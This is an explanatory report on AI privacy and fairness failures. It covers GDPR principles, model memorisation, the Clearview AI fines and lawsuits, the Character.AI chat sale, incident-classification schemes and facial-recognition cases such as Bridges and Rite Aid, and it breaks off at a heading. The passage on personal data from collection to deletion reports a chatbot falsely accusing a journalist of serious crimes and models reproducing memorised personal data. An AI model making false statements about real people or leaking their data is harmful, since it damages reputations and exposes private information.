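Most privacy cases start when an organisation has information that people never meant it to have, or uses information in a way they didn't expect. The applicants suing Workday have the opposite problem, because they lack the data they need to prove discrimination. A system can cause a privacy failure even when it works correctly. A face search that always returned the right name would cause no mistaken arrests, but it would threaten privacy more than one that often failed.

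### Personal data from collection to deletion

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a short list of principles to personal data for as long as an organisation holds it. Suppose a woman signs up for a meal-planning app with an AI assistant. The app's company could break one of these principles at every stage of handling her data.

| Stage | What the company does | Principle at issue |
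|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies her list of contacts without asking | Lawfulness |
| Collection | Records her location all day, though the recipes don't depend on it | Minimisation |
| Reuse | Trains a new model on her messages to the assistant | Purpose limitation |
| Inference | Wrongly concludes from her meals that she has diabetes | Accuracy |
| Memorisation | Releases a model that can repeat her messages to strangers | Security, minimisation |
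| Leakage | Leaves its chat records where hackers can copy them | Security |
| Retention | Keeps everything for years after she closes her account | Storage limitation |

Collecting personal data without consent can be lawful, because consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR. Companies often rely on another, their legitimate interest in using the data. That ground fails if the person's interests or fundamental rights outweigh the company's interests. The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes data on health or racial origin and biometric data used to identify someone. Under the minimisation principle, a company may collect only the data its purpose requires. This limit also applies to a developer who collects more images of faces to reduce racial gaps in error rates.

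Purpose limitation forbids an organisation from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Austria's Supreme Court found a breach in how the credit agency CRIF obtained data on millions of people from address publishers, according to *Oberster Gerichtshof*, a report by the Austrian privacy group noyb. AI gives companies a new motive to reuse data in this way, because almost any text or picture can serve as training data.

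Inference fits the principles less well, because the woman never supplied the fact in question. She can invoke the accuracy principle if the company is wrong about her diabetes, but not if it is right, and she may mind a correct guess even more. European law does cover some correct guesses. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special category data. By the same reasoning, a record of her meals could become health data once the company uses it to look for illness.

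Chatbots can also make false statements about real people. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the study of 202 cases from the AIAAIC Repository, describes a chatbot that accused a journalist of serious crimes because he had spent years reporting on trials for abuse and fraud. In five of the study's incidents, developers tried to remove false information or correct a system's behaviour, but the problem came back.

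Keeping data too long makes the other failures worse, since an organization can't leak or reuse what it has deleted. British police, for example, still search custody photographs that they should have deleted.

### What models remember

Deletion is harder once personal data has been used to train a model. Training adjusts a language model to make the correct next word in its training text more probable. The model mostly learns general patterns of language this way. But if a passage appears many times, or is so unusual that no general pattern predicts it, the model can reduce its errors by storing the passage almost whole. It may later reproduce the passage for someone who was not meant to see it.

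In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, at least half the time. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because to get 50 tokens in a row right half the time, a model must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6% (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5).

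People have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the internet, so the 42% figure is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised of one woman's messages. Repetition isn't essential for memorisation, though. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, a much older model, had memorised names, telephone numbers and email addresses, including some that appeared in only one training document.

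Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training or by using methods that limit the influence of any single record. In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it is insignificant. Otherwise the law may treat the model as containing personal data, and people could have a claim to have their data deleted from it as well as from the original file.

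### Contextual integrity and public photographs

The GDPR's principles set out what an organisation must do, but they don't explain why people object to some uses of information that was never secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered an explanation in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under her theory, contextual integrity, every social setting has norms about how information should pass between people. If a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much, the doctor may tell a specialist. Telling her employer the same thing would breach her privacy, because it would take the information out of the setting whose norms governed it.

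Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or payment. A change in any of them can violate the norms that govern the flow.

A woman is photographed at a political rally, and her friend posts the picture on a public page. The people likely to see it are friends, other people at the rally and the occasional stranger, who will probably never learn her name. A company then copies the picture and makes it searchable by face. The person in the picture is the same, but the sender is now a company she has never heard of, and the recipient may be a police officer in another country. The officer receives her identity and a link to her politics as well as the picture. The terms of access have also changed, because anyone with a snapshot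 of her in the street can now find the picture from the rally.

On this view, the fact that the photograph was public isn't a sufficient defence, because the company has created a new flow of information, separate from the one from her friend to whoever visited the page.

The theory is difficult to apply when people disagree about the norms, as they do for a social network that may be only a few years old. Norms also shift as companies' practices go unchallenged, so if everyone became used to face searches, they might seem acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum answers that breaking a norm only creates a presumption against a new practice. Defenders of the practice can overcome this presumption by showing that the practice serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did. A police force that has used a face search to identify an abused child can make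 such an argument, though it would have to explain why the search needs the faces of everybody else.

### How Clearview AI built its database

Clearview AI, a New York company that supplies face searches to police, is the best-known test of these ideas. It collected pictures from social media, news sites and other web pages, along with police mugshots and pictures from American public databases of convicted people, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The company stores a template of each face with information about the picture's source. A customer who uploads a photograph gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from.

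Hamilton (2026) notes in the American appeal ruling *In re Clearview AI* that such a search can reveal someone's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations. Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photographs when the Dutch regulator examined it, and by October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion.

Few people knew about any of this until *The New York Times* published an investigation in January 2020. Clearview's early customers included private companies, and the plaintiffs in the American case allege that it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. The company has since restricted its American business to government agencies and their contractors.

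### The European fines

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, as Brasseur (2022) reported. The Italian regulator found that the company had used pictures for a purpose other than the one people had posted them for, and had set no limit on how long it kept them. The regulator banned further collection and ordered Clearview to erase its data on people in Italy, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition*. France later added €5.2 million because the company hadn't complied with its order; DataGuidance's *France* (2022) gives both amounts. Austria's regulator found breaches in 2023 and ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data, but the European Data Protection Board's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) lists no fine.

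The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in 2024. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that Clearview had no legal ground for processing Dutch people's data, used biometric data unlawfully, didn't tell people what it was doing and failed to answer two people who asked to see their data. The regulator did not accept the company's business interests as a legitimate interest, and it treated the inclusion of children's pictures as an aggravating factor.

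The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, a little under half of the $225 million at which the parties to the American lawsuit valued the company in January 2024. Fines that large could have ruined it, but noyb says that Clearview ignored them and that the regulators found no way to enforce them against a company in the United States.

Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it. It rejected the French regulator's jurisdiction, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The decisions have so far proved largely unenforceable, but Clearview has done less to show that they were unlawful, because it didn't challenge them in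 the EU. It gave up its chance to appeal the Dutch fine by not objecting to the decision, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

In October 2025 noyb tried a different approach and filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers (Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025)). The GDPR lets member states set criminal penalties for some breaches, and Austria has done so. If a case succeeded, the managers could face prison and personal liability, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act, but the risk of arrest while travelling may worry executives more than a fine their company can ignore from New York.

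### The British appeal

Clearview did contest its UK fine of more than £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the data protection regulator, the ICO, had no jurisdiction over the company. A higher tribunal allowed the ICO's appeal in part in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026.

The British version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes three issues, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people. If it doesn't, the second is whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers. If it does, the third is whether working for foreign governments still puts Clearview outside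 the law, as the company argues. Clearview therefore has to win on the first issue and on one of the other two. On the third, Privacy International replies that only states, not their private suppliers, can claim the protection that states enjoy.

Clearview says that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The first argument has some force if monitoring means following a person in real time, since a search only looks up existing pictures. But those pictures may show where someone went, and with whom, over many years. A detective who gathered the same pictures by hand would find it hard to deny having looked into the person's behaviour. The second argument is about how deletion would affect the business, but a company can depend on data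 that it had no right to collect.

### The American settlement

American plaintiffs had no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so they used state laws. The strongest was the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois act. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out.

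A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the parties agreed on a payout equivalent to a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. The people in the database would receive the payout if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. If 100 million people shared $51.75 million equally, each would get about 52 cents before legal fees.

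However, Illinois residents would get ten shares each, while residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five and everyone else one. All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others, who all lived in the favoured states. State attorneys general also opposed it, 23 of them according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

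Two people who were each entitled to one share appealed. They objected that the settlement let Clearview carry on as before and tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had wronged them. As Hamilton explains, the court didn't consider either feature unfair in itself, partly because a trial might have bankrupted the company and left the victims with nothing. But in July 2026 it threw out the settlement's approval because nobody had represented the people entitled to one share.

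The ruling also contains the best case for Clearview. The company collected photographs that were already public, without hacking or deception, and the objectors couldn't name a statute that its current practices clearly violate. The lower court had noted that the database has helped solve crimes and clear people of false accusations. These points matter under American law, where the legality of copying a public photograph varies by state. They don't answer Nissenbaum's objection, which concerns what Clearview did with the photographs after copying them.

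The parties can now negotiate another settlement. A different case in California, which accuses Clearview of violating the state's constitution and privacy laws, had a jury trial set for 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Clearview took information from people who had never heard of it, whereas Character.AI's users gave theirs willingly by talking to AI companions, sometimes about matters they might not have told a friend. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Character.AI had once been worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

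Bankruptcy weakens a company's reason to respect its customers' confidences. Keeping those customers matters less once the company has to raise money for its creditors, and its records may be among the few things it can sell. American bankruptcy law restricts such sales when the company's privacy policy promised not to pass the data on, but many policies reserve the right to transfer data if the business is sold. Few users are likely to have this in mind when they start a conversation.

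Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

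The exception for minors is important, given the lawsuits, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may have their chats transferred with the adults'. Minors' data that is withheld from the buyer also still exists until someone deletes it, and somebody has to look after whatever stays with the bankrupt company.

For adults, the verdict under contextual integrity is less clear than it was for Clearview. If the buyer only uses old chats to continue the conversations, the information stays in much the same setting under a new owner. If the buyer uses them to target advertising or train an unrelated model, it breaks the terms on which people confided in their companions. The price doesn't show which use the buyer intends, because the bid covered the whole platform.

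### What AI changes, and who causes the failures

Two famous cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines 321 privacy incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and classifies each by whether AI created a new privacy risk, worsened a known one or made no meaningful difference. It starts from legal scholar Daniel Solove's catalogue of privacy violations, which predates modern AI, and identifies 12 kinds of risk that AI creates or worsens.

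Surveillance is an old risk that AI makes worse, partly because developers want so much training data. Deepfake pornography creates a new form of exposure because it can show a real person doing something they never did. Lee and colleagues added a category for software that supposedly infers someone's character or sexual orientation from their appearance. They named it after phrenology and physiognomy, two discredited methods of reading character from the skull and the face.

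They concluded that the usual technical protections address only some of these risks. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It doesn't protect a girl whose classmate feeds her photograph into an image generator, because this can happen even if her picture was never in the training data. The five-feature test handles her case better because the classmate took a picture from one setting and made something degrading from it for another.

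*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* used these 12 risks to define a privacy incident and looked for causes. The researchers downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports dated 2023 or 2024, selected those labelled as privacy or ethical issues, and added a few later ones, for a final set of 202. Two of the researchers then coded each report for the type of incident, its cause, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed.

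Only 29 incidents (14%) arose in training, while 62 (31%) arose when an organisation deployed a system and 124 (61%) when people used one. Ten involved unclear or misleading information for users. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident could have several problems. The most common type of incident was fake or non-consensual content, such as deepfakes. In all seven cases that combined non-consensual images with harassment, the victims included children.

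Faults in the AI itself, such as errors and bias, contributed to 25 incidents (12%), and developers' decisions to build harmful functions contributed to 10 (5%). People's misuse or misunderstanding of AI contributed to 69 (34%). The study traces many of the incidents to poor decisions by organisations and failure to comply with the law. Several social networks, for instance, used people's profiles to train AI without proper consent, and some opted users in by default. One regional police force secretly tested analytical software on real citizens' data without realising that it could link several databases and uncover far more than the force was looking for.

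The sample probably omits many relevant reports. When the researchers checked 20 random reports without a privacy or ethics label, 12 met the study's definitions. At that rate, about 250 of the roughly 410 reports they had set aside would have qualified, more than the study included. The researchers found similar patterns in the 20 and decided they had enough material. That is reasonable for listing types of failure, but it makes the percentages less reliable.

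Public reports may also exaggerate the role of organisations. A journalist can read a company's terms of service and discover that it never asked for consent, but can seldom find out why a model produced a particular answer. Even with full information, the causes of a privacy failure would overlap, just as software errors and careless checks both contribute to wrongful arrests.

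## How a failure is assigned to fairness, privacy or another principle

Researchers and database editors classify failures by reading reports and applying a list of categories. In the largest databases, software assigns the categories. Courts and regulators decide which laws an organisation has broken. One method may put a case under privacy and another under fairness without either being wrong, so a count of cases by principle depends partly on who or what labelled them.

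### Human coders

Researchers usually have two people code the same cases separately and then measure how often they agree. Wei and Zhou agreed perfectly on racial discrimination and privacy, but they had designed the categories themselves.

People who work from someone else's instructions may agree less. In the pilot study behind MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Severity is probably harder to judge than whether a case concerns privacy, so agreement on principles could be higher.

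The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. One scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies incidents by harm, separating tangible harm, such as injury or damage, from intangible harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. Coders mark each GMF entry as known or only potential, because news reports seldom reveal the technical cause.

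Classifying incidents is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that when the database had more than 750 incidents, only 214 had a CSET classification and 188 a GMF one. Editors also have to decide what counts as a single incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal once or record each family's case separately, so the total for discrimination could rise by one or by thousands.

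### How the OECD's monitor labels cases

Software can label far more cases than people can. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,900 incidents and hazards. The monitor's current pipeline, in use since November 2024, has five steps.

1. The monitor retrieves clusters of news stories that its news service, Event Registry, has tagged with AI-related concepts. These include artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition.
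2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards clusters whose summaries look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest.
3. The same two models classify the individual articles in each cluster. If the articles get different verdicts, the cluster takes the most common one.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds metadata such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
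5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The retrieval concepts may favour some of the standard cases. Facial recognition is one of these concepts, so a story about a face search can enter the monitor even if Event Registry hasn't tagged it as a story about AI. A story about a lender's "score" or a data broker would need some other tag to be included. This could raise facial recognition's share of the monitor's records, though nobody has measured by how much.

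Records also have labels for AI principles. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the monitor's earlier classifier, lists ten, and recent records use labels from the same list:

- fairness
- privacy and data governance
- respect of human rights
- democracy and human autonomy
- human wellbeing
- safety
- robustness and digital security
- transparency and explainability
- accountability
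- sustainability

A record can have several of these labels. They overlap, since privacy and freedom from discrimination are both human rights. A wrongful arrest after a false match could reasonably get at least five labels.

### How accurate the labels are

The OECD published accuracy figures for the classifier it used before November 2024. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the classifier flags):

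F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier scored 90 out of 100 for detecting AI incidents, but the test set had 245 incidents and only 94 other stories. A program that called every story an incident would have had an F1 score of 84, with 72% precision and 100% recall. However, the OECD chose other stories that resembled incidents, which made them harder to tell apart.

The classifier scored only 57 for the type of harm. It had to choose one of seven options, including physical harm, financial harm and violation of rights, and it chose the wrong one for about 43% of incidents. It also had little information, because it read only the sentence in which it had detected the incident and the next two. The OECD reported scores of 76 for severity and 67 for the groups harmed, but none for the principle labels.

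In its description of the current pipeline, the OECD names the models and explains each step but gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell how often a "privacy" or "fairness" label is right. The labels have probably improved, because GPT-4o is much better at interpreting text than the older classifier. The OECD is also relabelling its older records with the new method, so a researcher who repeats an earlier count may get a different result.

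### Two labelled cases

The monitor lists the criminal complaint that noyb filed against Clearview in October 2025 under four principles: privacy and data governance, respect of human rights, accountability, and transparency and explainability. It doesn't list the complaint under fairness. This is defensible, since the complaint concerned the collection of photographs and would have been the same if the software were equally accurate for everyone. But someone who searched the monitor for fairness cases would miss Clearview, the best-known supplier of police face searches.

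The models can also classify similar articles differently. The OECD's *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* lists 29 articles, of which the software classified 23 as reports of an incident and six as "complementary information", meaning follow-up news. It classified noyb's announcement in German as an incident report and the one in English as complementary information. CNA and *The Star* ran stories under the same headline on the same day, and the software classified these differently too. The majority rule settles such disagreements about whether something is an incident, but the principle labels probably have no such safeguard, because o3-mini seems to assign them from three articles.

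The second case is the 2026 intrusion at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The security firm Cathedral exploited a flaw in third-party software and exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate accounts. The OECD's monitor labelled this a failure of privacy and data governance, and also of robustness and digital security. The monitor counted the breach as an AI incident because the accounts belonged to an AI service, although Claude had not malfunctioned and the intruders did not reach the text it had generated.

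The Clearview and Anthropic cases are both labelled privacy failures, although they have little else in common. Clearview's product was working as the company intended, while Anthropic lost data in an ordinary security breach that could have happened to an online shop.

The monitor sometimes applies the fairness label even more loosely. In the same month, it gave the label to a case in which South Korean pupils used AI smart glasses to cheat in exams. Cheating is unfair in the everyday sense, but it has nothing to do with race or any other protected trait. But the monitor gave neither a fairness nor a privacy label to a lawsuit over the EU's faulty biometric border system, because the stories were about delays and queues. The number of fairness labels therefore does not show how many systems are biased.

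### The MIT classifier

By contrast, the classifier that sorts the AI Incident Database into the MIT domains makes two separate requests to a language model for each incident, according to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). In the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms, and assigns a domain, a narrower subdomain and a causal category. The causal category covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

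In the second, the model rates the severity of ten types of harm, including privacy infringement and differential treatment. It receives only the structured list of harms because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can check it. Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's.

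The 2026 pilot study tested eight language models against a consensus the two reviewers reached by discussing their disagreements. On the seven domains, most models matched this consensus about as often as the reviewers had agreed with each other before the discussion. On the narrower subdomains, some models did worse by about one incident, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of ten. This pilot is probably the evidence for MIT's claim that its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

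A model can beat the baseline of agreement between two human experts without being more accurate than either of them. Suppose the experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only about 65% of cases. If the consensus labels are all correct, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match them in 80% of cases.

The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline in all five classifications. But the team had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

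Mengesha and colleagues obtained a similar result when they used a language model to assess incidents involving injuries from autonomous vehicles and incidents involving chatbots. For vehicles, agreement averaged 0.69 between the model and people, compared with 0.56 between people. For chatbots, the averages were 0.81 and 0.68. Each comparison used no more than six pairs of raters, and neither topic concerned race or privacy.

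Another problem is that the MIT classifier must choose one domain per incident, which better models won't fix. If police arrest the wrong man after searching photographs that a company copied without permission, the case can go under discrimination or privacy, but not both. The severity ratings retain some of the information this leaves out, because they cover both kinds of harm. The MIT team suggests scoring the relevance of every domain instead. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, already allows several domains per incident.

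### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

A court usually considers only the wrongs a claimant alleges, but a claimant can allege several at once. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a single police trial of facial recognition had broken the law in three ways.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software compared passers-by with watchlists of 400 to 800 people and deleted the images of anyone who didn't match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once on a busy shopping street in Cardiff and once at a defence exhibition. He wasn't on a watchlist, and he complained that the police had scanned him at all.

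A lower court rejected all his claims, but the Court of Appeal accepted three of his five grounds:

- The interference with his right to private life was not "in accordance with the law", because no clear guidance covered where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist.
- The police's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because they had written it on the basis that the trial didn't infringe that right.
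- The police had breached their equality duty, because they hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate because the court considered the potential benefits great and the effect on him minor. The privacy ruling was therefore mainly about missing rules, and the police could do much of what it required by writing clearer ones, without scanning fewer people.

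The equality ruling fits even less well with how databases record racial bias, because a coder looking for a victim wouldn't find one in this case. The court noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. The police lost because they had never checked whether it was, and the equality duty concerns process rather than outcome.

The police offered evidence from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false ones concerned white people. But to calculate false positive rates, he also needed to know how many people of each race the cameras had scanned, and the software had deleted those images as a privacy safeguard. The software wrongly flagged white people about 3.6 times as often as everyone else if 95% of the people scanned were white, but only about a third as often if 99.5% were. A mostly white watchlist could also explain why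 most false alerts concerned white people, since the software is most likely to confuse people of the same ethnic origin.

The manufacturer refused to release details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal said the refusal might be understandable but didn't relieve the police of their duty. The court also said it wasn't enough for officers to review every alert, because people also make mistakes when they compare faces. The only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully.

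### The Rite Aid case

In a 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treated a similar failure as an unfair commercial practice. According to the FTC, the chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it had linked to shoplifting or other trouble. Many of the stored pictures were of poor quality, and some came from employees' phones or news stories.

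The software produced thousands of false matches and sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. This compares neighbourhoods, so it is only indirect evidence that error rates differed by customers' race.

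Under American law, a commercial practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. In the Rite Aid case, the injury was mostly false accusation and humiliation. The FTC listed the heightened risk to some racial groups among several dangers that Rite Aid had failed to address. The company had also not tested the software's accuracy, screened out poor-quality pictures, tracked false matches or trained its staff properly. The FTC argued that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis for believing that any given alert was likely to be accurate. That argument would apply even if the errors had affected every racial group equally.

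The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Because the parties settled, no court tested the allegations. The AI Incident Database gave race more prominence than the FTC had. Its title for the incident, as given in *Report 3512*, is "Rite Aid Facial Recognition Disproportionately Misidentified Minority Shoppers as Shoplifters".

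The racial part of such a case may now be harder to bring. In August 2026 the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The agency argued that pursuing discrimination without evidence of intent exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The FTC could still pursue a careless retailer for false accusations against customers in general. The official record would then describe a consumer protection failure, and a coder relying on it might never learn of a racial gap.

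### What fairness means in law and in machine learning

In machine learning, fairness usually means that some statistic is equal across groups. For live face matching, one such condition is:

false alerts in group A / people in A who aren't on the watchlist = false alerts in group B / people in B who aren't on the watchlist

Engineers could instead require that every group have the same miss rate, or that alerts be equally reliable for every group. The COMPAS dispute showed that meeting one condition can make it impossible to meet another.

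Data protection law has a different idea of fairness. The British act that applied in *Bridges* requires police processing of personal data to be "lawful and fair". Fair processing broadly means handling information as people would reasonably expect, without misleading them or harming them unjustifiably. South Wales Police displayed "Fair Processing Notices" on its vans to tell passers-by about the cameras. A shop that secretly scanned its customers with software equally accurate for every race could satisfy the engineers' condition and still process the data unfairly. A large racial gap in error rates could also make processing legally unfair if it harmed people without justification, but the law doesn't set a required ratio between those rates.

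A false match can breach a separate data protection principle, the duty to keep personal data accurate, depending on how an officer records it. If the software wrongly picks out a man and the officer records that he was at a burglary, the record is false. It would be true if the officer had written only that the software returned him as a possible match.

Even organisations with legal duties can mix up these principles. The judgment in *Bridges* quotes a South Wales Police policy document that has a heading for each principle, but the headings seem to have shifted by one place. The text under "data minimisation" includes a promise to collect data for legitimate purposes, the text under "accuracy" is about collecting only necessary information, and the text under "storage limitation" is about keeping watchlists accurate.

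### One case under several schemes

The table classifies the Rite Aid case under six schemes. Only the last row reports what an official body alleged. The other rows apply each scheme's definitions to the FTC's account, and another coder might classify the case differently.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Likely place of the Rite Aid case |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm | Mostly intangible harm, such as violations of rights |
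| GMF | Purpose and technical cause | Face recognition, with biased training data as a potential cause |
| MIT domains | Main type of risk | Discrimination and toxicity |
| OECD principles | Values affected | Fairness, privacy and data governance, respect of human rights, accountability |
| UK data protection law, if it applied | Duties breached | Lawfulness and fairness, accuracy |
| FTC | Legal wrong | Unfair practice, and breach of an earlier order on data security |

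Most of these labels identify the value or duty at stake but not what went wrong. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. A fairness label wouldn't show whether the main cause was a racial gap in the software, a poor picture or a failure to check where he had been. These causes call for different remedies: better software, a minimum standard for pictures, or a rule that officers must find other evidence before an arrest.

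Some schemes record causes, but often too broadly to suggest a remedy. Under the MIT causal categories, the Rite Aid case would probably count as unintentional harm after deployment, which would also describe many car crashes. GMF is more specific, but applying it requires technical details that companies seldom release. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can use several schemes at once because harm and cause are separate questions. They worry more about inconsistent definitions of an incident, since these can determine what a company must report.

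### Shared labels and differences between sectors

The best argument for shared labels is that cases can't be compared without them. A government considering a face search system, for example, might want to find every recorded failure of similar systems abroad, which it can't do if each country describes them in its own way. The OECD has therefore developed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, narrowed from 88. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the AI system's connection to it. This lets countries compare basic facts even if they disagree about which principle matters most.

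Comparisons over time also need categories that stay stable as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technologies in use before transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme would make old and new counts hard to compare. Principles such as privacy and fairness last longer because they don't refer to any technology, which is also why they can cover cases as different as Clearview's and Anthropic's.

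An alternative is to study failures within the sector where they happen. *A sector-based approach to AI ethics* (Burema, Debowski-Weimann and colleagues, 2023) analysed media reports on 125 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository in policing, healthcare, education, politics and the car industry. Problems with bias, privacy, accuracy, transparency and security occurred across sectors, while misinformation and safety problems were specific to particular ones. The meaning and consequences of the same problem could differ between sectors, and AI often reproduced problems that the sector already had.

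A coder could label two facial recognition failures as racial bias even though they need different remedies. If software fails to recognise a Black student's face before an online exam, the student may miss the exam, and the university can offer another way to prove identity. If police software makes a false match, an innocent person may go to jail, and the remedy depends on how officers investigate crimes.

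Burema and colleagues consider general principles relevant across sectors and don't propose abandoning them. Their sample averages only 25 incidents per sector, too few to show how common each problem is in, say, healthcare. A sector-based approach also suits systems used in several sectors less well. A police force and a shop may use the same face search product, and every sector in the study may use the same general-purpose chatbot.

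## Where protecting privacy and reducing racial bias conflict

A case can have both a fairness label and a privacy label, but the remedies for the two problems may conflict. South Wales Police, for example, couldn't calculate false alert rates by race because it had deleted the images of passers-by to protect their privacy.

Similar conflicts arise when developers collect photographs of under-represented groups, when they limit what a model can reveal about the people in its training data, and when a fix for racial bias would also make a surveillance tool more effective.

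### Data on race and the AI Act

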